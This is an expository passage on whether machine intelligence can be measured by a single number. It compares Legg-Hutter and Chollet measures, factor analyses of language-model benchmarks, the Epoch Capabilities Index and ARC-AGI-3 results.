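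Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs 0.3 of experience and the other 0.7. Leaving out value and skill, which are the same for both, the faster learner gets 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1 and the slower one gets 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.5. A program that already contained the solution would get 0, however well it played, because playing would require no generalisation.

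An agent that learns quickly also scores higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, because it collects more reward. But the measure has no penalty for knowledge the agent had from the start or for the computing power it uses. Legg and Hutter point out that we wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. This is also a good objection to dividing by mass, as Freitas's Sentience Quotient does.

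The two measures can therefore rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders. A table that listed a good action for every situation in a huge range of environments would be impossibly large, but Legg and Hutter accept that it would be highly intelligent by their definition, because they care only about how well it works. On Chollet's measure it would score close to zero, and a child who learned a few of the same tasks from scratch would rank above it.

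Chollet's measure still requires someone to pick the range of tasks, decide how much each is worth and set the level of skill that counts as success. Chollet calls the task values and skill levels subjective. The measure also needs a fixed reference machine, and its quantities, like Legg and Hutter's, cannot be computed exactly. A user could count computing time, energy or risk as well as information, and each choice would favour different systems.

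Chollet accepts these choices as part of measuring intelligence. He thinks we can currently assess only the range of tasks that matters to people, so a test for AI should use human tasks and assume the knowledge people are born with. He built his ARC puzzles on this principle. He doesn't claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a similar view. It expresses doubt that intelligence is only efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as a sign of it.

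### The case against any single number

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a popular case against such measures in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people couldn't do. He compared the idea of a single line of intelligence to the old ladder of nature.

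A person could be worse than a squirrel at remembering where acorns are buried and still score higher on any sensible combination of tasks, so the squirrel example shows only that people aren't better than other animals at everything. Kelly's conclusion that "smarter" has no meaning also requires an argument that no combination of tasks is better than the others.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any single number for intelligence must be arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they deny that it leads to a number. To get one, we would have to divide all mental work into types of task, weight each type, score a system on every type and combine the scores. We might also want a rule that prevents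 brilliance at one task from making up for incompetence at the rest. If Model X, built on one set of these choices, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

They think using people as the standard doesn't solve the problem. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so we could equally use apes. People also fail in most environments in the universe, such as the deep sea and interstellar space, and they can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A measure built on human tasks favours what our species happens to be good at, while one built on all possible tasks needs weights, which there is no neutral way to choose.

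Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's come close to being a Model X and a Model Y, a pair that Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't construct themselves. Both measures have careful justifications, and they disagree about the giant table. Leike and Hutter's proof also supports the argument by showing that even a measure designed to avoid human bias needs an arbitrary choice. But the proof relies on weights that nobody considers plausible, and the giant table couldn't exist, so neither shows that plausible models often disagree about real systems.

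They add that if intelligence matters morally in itself, an AI could deserve moral consideration even if its abilities were very unlike ours. But if intelligence matters only because intelligent beings also tend to have feelings or belong to a moral community, an AI's intelligence may be weak evidence that it deserves consideration, since these traits may not go together in machines as they do in people.

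### Rough comparisons

One reply is that we rarely need an exact number, and that rough comparisons hold under most reasonable weightings. Whether they do depends on which agents we compare. In the earlier example, A leads only if the first environment has more than about 53 per cent of the combined weight, so a small change in the weights can reverse the order. But if agent C scores 0.9 and 0.6 in the two environments, and agent D scores 0.2 and 0.65, C leads unless the first environment has less than about 7 per cent of the weight, and anyone who wanted to rank D higher would have to explain why that environment should hardly count.

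This reply answers the objection for pairs like C and D. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", so they accept that some comparisons don't depend on the details. But the objection still holds for pairs like A and B, and the reply can't provide exact distances. It also requires a judgement about which weightings are reasonable, and that judgement will usually reflect human interests.

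### Being better at everything

The strongest reply to Kelly is that if one agent is better than another at every task, Model X and Model Y must rank them in the same order, as long as both give higher scores for better performance on each task. If an AI outperformed people at every task on a long list, we could call it more intelligent than people on those tasks without settling how much each one counts.

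It only works for a limited list, however. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. If two agents behave differently, there is a situation in which they choose different actions. Some environment leads to that situation, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other. Even a superintelligence would therefore lose to a foolish agent in some environment, such as one that punishes every correct answer.

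Such environments may be too artificial to worry about, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already covers only domains of interest. But if we leave some environments out, we are choosing what counts. Choosing tasks is less troublesome than choosing exact weights, because people who disagree about how much mathematics or medicine matters can still agree that both belong on the list. The reply also gives only a partial order, which may leave some pairs of agents unranked and doesn't measure how far apart the others are.

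### The comparison with strength

Scott Alexander replies that everyday concepts don't need to be exact. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he wrote that arguments about an intelligence explosion require intelligence to exist only "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". He compared it with physical strength. Strength is also a composite, since a person can have strong arms and weak legs, but different measures of it correlate, so we can say that a weightlifter is stronger than a small child without agreeing on a formula.

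If intelligence is like strength, much of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim is right. There would be no uniquely correct way to combine its parts, and asking whether a system's intelligence is 3.56 would make no more sense than asking the same about a person's strength. But "more intelligent" could still be meaningful and useful, because a composite can predict many things, as g does, even if people could have put it together differently.

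The comparison is less helpful for very different kinds of agent. An ant can carry many times its own weight and an elephant can't, but the elephant can carry far more in total. A crane can lift more than either, but it can't open a jar. Chollet uses physical fitness to make a similar point. He expects that if we tested people at running, swimming and throwing, the results would all correlate and yield a general factor of fitness. This wouldn't mean that a very fit person could cope with the surface of Venus, or that the factor would be useful for comparing people with fish.

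A fuzzy concept of intelligence may also be too weak to support the argument for an intelligence explosion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it can at least be ordered. Exponential growth also requires meaningful distances between levels of intelligence. Defenders could avoid the problem by talking about something narrower, such as how quickly AI systems make progress in AI research. An AI that kept speeding up this research could set off a rapid series of improvements even if nobody could put a number on its overall intelligence. But this narrower argument wouldn't establish which other abilities would improve, or by how much.

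How useful a single number is for AI therefore depends on whether abilities rise together in machines as they do in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that correlations matter, since they say a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated.

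## A general factor in AI models and their uneven abilities

Researchers can check whether abilities rise together in AI models by treating the models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, then calculating correlations and extracting factors as they would for people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses this method and calls the analogy mathematical rather than cognitive. The factors show which scores go together, but they don't show what happens inside a model.

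### The positive manifold in AI models

In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Two studies in 2024 found one dominant factor. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues compared about 100 models and found that a single component accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation in the models' scores. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent. They thought this factor reflected achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled crystallized ability and they found little sign of fluid ability.

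Two studies from 2026 also found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, one factor accounted for almost 70 per cent of the variation, although up to three components were larger than random data would produce.

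Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories. These correlations show that the benchmarks do not measure unrelated abilities, although *AI Cartography* (2026) says many leaderboards assume they do.

If a factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation, a typical benchmark has a loading of about 0.87 on it. The typical loading was 0.62 for the 42 tests in the study of 436 adults.

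### Release date, size and shared data

The general factor is stronger among AI models than among those adults partly because samples of AI models mix systems released years apart. Similarly, if we tested 5-year-olds and 18-year-olds together, the 18-year-olds would do better on nearly everything, so a strong factor would appear even if abilities were unrelated among people of the same age.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of release date. Before he did so, one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores among 19 models that had all been tested on the same five benchmarks. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model's score was above or below the line. One factor still accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, so the factor reflects more than newer models being better.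 But this correction doesn't remove the effect of model size, because companies often release large and small versions of a model on the same day.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the main factor is largely a stand-in for a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores. This statistical model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

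If larger models are better at everything because they are larger, general ability in AI may still be real, with size as its cause. Similarly, if brain volume had accounted for nearly all of g in people, psychologists would have said they had found its cause.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is another likely cause. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one measure of capability and looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training method, and on average, ten times as much compute raised their capability by more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

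Researchers can't explain most of g in people, but they know of causes that raise AI models' scores on many benchmarks at once. These causes act from outside, as good schooling does, so they leave open what changes inside the model. Training might improve one general method of reasoning, as Spearman's theory would suggest, or add thousands of separate skills, as Thomson's would. In the second case, models that learn from similar internet text would acquire many of the same skills. Krakauer adds that companies know the popular benchmarks and try to do well on them, so scores could rise together because companies work on many skills at once.

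Experiments could help separate these explanations, because developers can train two models that differ in only one respect. If extra training on programming also improved a model's mathematics and its understanding of stories, that would be evidence that skills support one another or share a mechanism. Psychologists can't run such a controlled experiment on a child's whole education.

### Is the factor getting weaker?

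Krakauer thinks that AI abilities have become less closely correlated. On four benchmarks, the main factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent over the next six months, and 64 per cent after that. The last period began with the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. However, these figures come from only eight, seven and four models respectively. With four models, the main factor must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the data, and Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm a second factor.

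He also removed the main factor from the scores on five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science questions (0.59), and primary-school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53). Arithmetic and science were negatively correlated (−0.80). He concludes that specialised abilities lie beneath the general factor.

Some of the negative correlation comes from the method. The main factor gave all five benchmarks nearly the same weight, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. A model that does better than expected on one benchmark must then do worse on others. If the remaining scores are equally spread out on every benchmark, their correlations will average −0.25 in any data set, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The benchmarks whose scores still rose and fell together are his better evidence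 for specialisation.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Benchmarks often become too easy within a few years, so an old model and a new one may have no useful test in common. Ho and colleagues' method, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), puts them on one scale anyway. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

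This is Rasch's formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single question and an added slope. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 should score 5, 50 and 95 per cent. With a slope of 1, they should score 27, 50 and 73 per cent.

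A computer estimates all these numbers together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

Overlapping results let us compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Suppose models P and Q were tested on an easy benchmark, and Q and R on a hard one. Q's two scores help us estimate how much harder the second benchmark is, so we can compare P with R.

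The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, as with Elo ratings, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between these two models.

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, which would make it an interval scale. But the equal steps, as in Rasch's model, come from the choice of formula, not from the benchmark results.

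Epoch AI illustrates what the points mean with benchmark scores from models at different levels. GPT-4, at about 126, solved 92 per cent of a set of primary-school arithmetic problems and 1 per cent of a mock competition exam. GPT-5, at 150, got 87 per cent on the same exam and 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of much harder mathematics problems. A gain of ten points can therefore raise a model's score a lot on one benchmark and barely change it on another that is far too easy or too hard. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete in METR's tests.

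### The frontier from 126 to 174

Epoch AI gives these values for some of the models that set records, with the range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
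| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The ranges for the last two models overlap so much that we can't be confident which is more capable.

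An Epoch AI page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), gives OpenAI's flagship model a score of 167. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, which is higher than expected from the trend for reasoning models before Astra.

Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on how perfect scores are adjusted. This can matter because the original formula reaches 100 per cent only at infinite capability. If we replace a perfect score with 99.9 per cent instead of 99, that formula places the model about 1.5 times as far above the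 benchmark's difficulty.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two similar ones would nearly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They suspect that their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and acknowledge that no single number can fully describe what a model can do.

### What remains after the first dimension

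Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what variation in benchmark scores is left after removing the general dimension. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, two components account for most of the variation. The first roughly matches the ECI. The second, "Claudiness", combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models.

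Two models with the same score on the index can therefore have very different abilities. One version of Claude Opus 4.1 and one of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both have an ECI of 138.6, but on the mock competition exam the Claude model scored 40 per cent and the Gemini model 73 per cent.

Ho and colleagues take such differences as weak evidence that companies prioritise different abilities, with Anthropic focusing more on code and Google DeepMind on tasks that involve images. If so, the second dimension may change when companies change their priorities. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) still finds that Claude models perform above their general level in software engineering. But their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general level there.

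### Weaknesses that all models share

AI models can have very uneven abilities even when there is a strong general factor. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 on planning a journey. The scores on the two tasks correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the differences between the models, yet every model is far worse at planning than at mathematics. Correlations depend only on how the models differ from one another, so they can't reveal a weakness that all the models share.

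Researchers have to compare models with something other than each other to find such weaknesses. Krakauer describes one such comparison, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. They defined artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and based their test on the hierarchy of human abilities that Cattell, Horn and Carroll developed. The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories.

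The total again depends on how we combine the parts. With equal weights, a high score in mathematics can make up for missing memory. If the total were instead the lowest of the ten scores, GPT-5 would have scored 0. Reporting the ten scores separately avoids this choice and gives more information about what the model could do.

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed a more detailed profile called ADeLe. They rate each test question on 18 scales by how much it demands of various abilities and kinds of knowledge, then measure how a model's success falls as each demand rises. In a technical blog, the ADeLe Team argues that anyone who judges a model by its average benchmark score is assuming that users will give it the same kinds of task as the benchmark. That assumption was reasonable for specialised programs but isn't for general-purpose ones. With a profile, we can compare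 a model's abilities with the demands of a new task.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Newer models are still uneven. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, whose problems are far beyond most adults. People solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover, but Astra scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions.

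The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published a second result on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that passes observations to a model, manages its record of earlier moves and carries out its actions. The standard harness treats all companies' models alike, while the other used features that OpenAI had designed for managing this record.

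Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, like a person's results on a memory test with and without a notebook. The standard score is better for comparing models, and the higher one shows what Astra can do with more suitable software. The 37-point difference came entirely from the test setup, so "Astra's score" is ambiguous unless we name the harness.

Weaknesses can also shrink quickly, so a profile of AI models' abilities may be out of date within months. By ARC Prize's figures, the best model scored 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July.

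### Should people and AI share one line?

*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* (Expertium, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2025, asked people to stop putting AI on graphs like Yudkowsky's. Expertium had asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and received 401, yet the same model could write computer code and use dozens of languages. Expertium argued that no person has this mix of abilities, so people and AI can't share a one-dimensional scale.

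The word count was a poor example. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, explained that language models process text in pieces called tokens, which don't always match words. He compared the task to asking a person to speak until they had said 269 words beginning with T. Commenter sam b gave the word-count task to a newer model, OpenAI's o3, which got it right. Expertium replied that the argument didn't depend on any one task, because models could match experts at some things and be useless at others.

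sam b agreed that the line was a poor description of current models, but defended it as a picture of the long trend. He expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. On a graph of that whole change, the uneven period would be short. Expertium thought that even then the line would be a bad way to describe what had happened. In this view, AI might soon be superhuman at advanced mathematics and only moderately good at ordering pizza.

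The two sides mostly disagree about what the graph is for. It works reasonably well before AI passes people at anything important and after it has passed them at nearly everything, because the ranking of AI and people then hardly depends on how we weight the tasks. In between, the graph is misleading because different abilities reach the human level at different times, as Hanson's view of intelligence implies. Someone who wants to know which jobs AI can do next year needs a date for each ability, even if the whole change takes only five years.

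The ECI can't settle the dispute, because it compares AI models only with one another. It rates benchmarks by how difficult they are for AI, and people find different things difficult. An ordinary adult would look more capable than most models if tested on ARC-AGI-3, but less capable than nearly all recent ones if tested on FrontierMath.
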